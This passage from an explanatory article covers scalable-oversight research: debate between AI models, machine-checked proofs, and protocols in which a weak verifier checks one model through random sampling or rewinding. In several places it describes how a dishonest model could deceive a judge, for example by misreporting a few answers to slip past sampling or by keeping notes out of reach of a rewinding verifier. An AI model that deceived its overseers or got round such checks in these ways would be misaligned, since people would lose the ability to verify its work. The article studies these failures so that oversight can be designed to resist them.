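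Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. both defend this restriction on the grounds that human judgement is imprecise. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgements and people get 1 per cent of them wrong, about ten will be wrong even when everybody is honest. This is a good reason to distrust a conclusion that rests on 1,000 opinions about whether studies were well designed, but a much weaker reason to distrust one that rests on 1,000 multiplications, which a computer can do without error.

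An honest debater can sometimes find a more stable argument by using a different kind of evidence. A programmer who can't show that every line of a large change is correct can offer many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program still holds if any one of them is in doubt. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest side in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In the debate about the two pipes, for example, the argument from perpetual motion supported the right answer without relying on any of the details about pressure.

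Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each of the basic claims that people judge. Their construction uses majority votes, which the mathematician John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. They acknowledge that it may be hard to know whether evidence is independent. If 50 studies reuse one faulty data set, they can all be wrong, and a judge who counts them as 50 votes will overestimate the support for the conclusion.

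Mathematics can create redundancy, but this doesn't help debaters who lack the answers. For each set of numbers from 2 to 17, one could ask whether it contains an odd number of divisors of 323. The answer is yes for the half of the sets that contain 17. A debater that claimed there were no divisors would be wrong about half of these questions, instead of one in 16 questions about individual numbers. For RSA-2048, however, nobody could answer such questions about large sets without knowing the factor. Irving gave a similar reason for requiring the honest debater to be able to answer its own subclaims. Without that condition, he wrote, one could always create plenty of independent evidence by encoding the problem algebraically.

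Nobody has measured how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes thought it was easy to give examples where they can't, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations, but she allowed that such cases might be rare. Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof and the judge can't. They argue over whether the textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to explain why the textbook's author would probably have chosen the proof it describes. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this test.

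### Machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to debate only the claims that depend on human judgement. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant questions divide neatly into these two kinds.

This would settle the debate about RSA-2048. The honest debater could write a Lean proof that the number is composite, and the computer would check every multiplication. The dishonest debater would have to prove that each range contains no divisor. At least one of those proofs would be missing, because the claim is false for any range that contains a factor, even though nobody knows which range that is.

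For the bridge, Lean could check that the 1,000 calculations follow from the figures for the steel, the soil and the traffic, but not that the figures are right. If the design is safe only when all the figures are accurate, the argument is still conjunctive, although much shorter. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the engineer says it means. In the streetcar puzzle, the dishonest claim was that the rails do work on the car. A proof could correctly show what follows from that claim, but the judge would still need to know some physics to reject the claim itself.

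### Checking one model without an opponent

Two other protocols from 2026 use a similar condition to remove the need for a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. In its protocols, a single model tries to convince a weaker verifier that a computation involving many human judgements has a certain result. One example is checking a long legal contract, where a person would have to judge every passage.

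The computation has to be robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. In the simplest protocol, the model lists all the questions and answers and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing any answer later. It then proves cryptographically that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks people those questions. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, and the verifier misses all of them at most 14 per cent of the time. With ε at 1 per cent, that takes 200 questions, however long the contract is.

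Chen and colleagues assume robustness because earlier work had proved that no such protocol can handle every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. They suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but they leave this as an open problem.

Repeating each check doesn't solve the problem for a conjunctive argument. Suppose five people check each of the bridge's 1,000 calculations and the majority answer is accepted. A dishonest model has to misreport three answers out of 5,000, or 0.06 per cent, to hide the one mistake. With one person per calculation, it would have to misreport one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Asking more people protects against honest slips, but makes the lie slightly harder to find by sampling.

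In another of their protocols, the verifier asks only one question and the computation need not be robust, but the answers must follow a certain kind of algebraic formula. The protocol doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' limit, which applies to judgements with no known structure. A database can be encoded as such a formula, but nobody knows how to encode human judgement that way.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with saved copies of the model. The verifier asks about one part of the record, restores the model to its earlier state and asks about another part. The restored model has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. Cross-examination in debate relies on the same method, and both fail if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

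Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. A small classifier stood in for the human judge, guessing the digit from six visible pixels and getting it right 59 per cent of the time. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses about one image. The verifier typically queried the classifier only 74 to 80 times, regardless of the number of votes. At the largest sizes, the model took about 60 times as long as counting the votes directly would have.

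The majority was already fairly secure for all 50 images, so the test doesn't show how common robust questions are. Guan and colleagues also note that for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without a model's help by sampling about 80 guesses itself. The protocol would be useful for computations that do more with the answers, such as using earlier answers to choose later questions, but they have not yet tested it on these.
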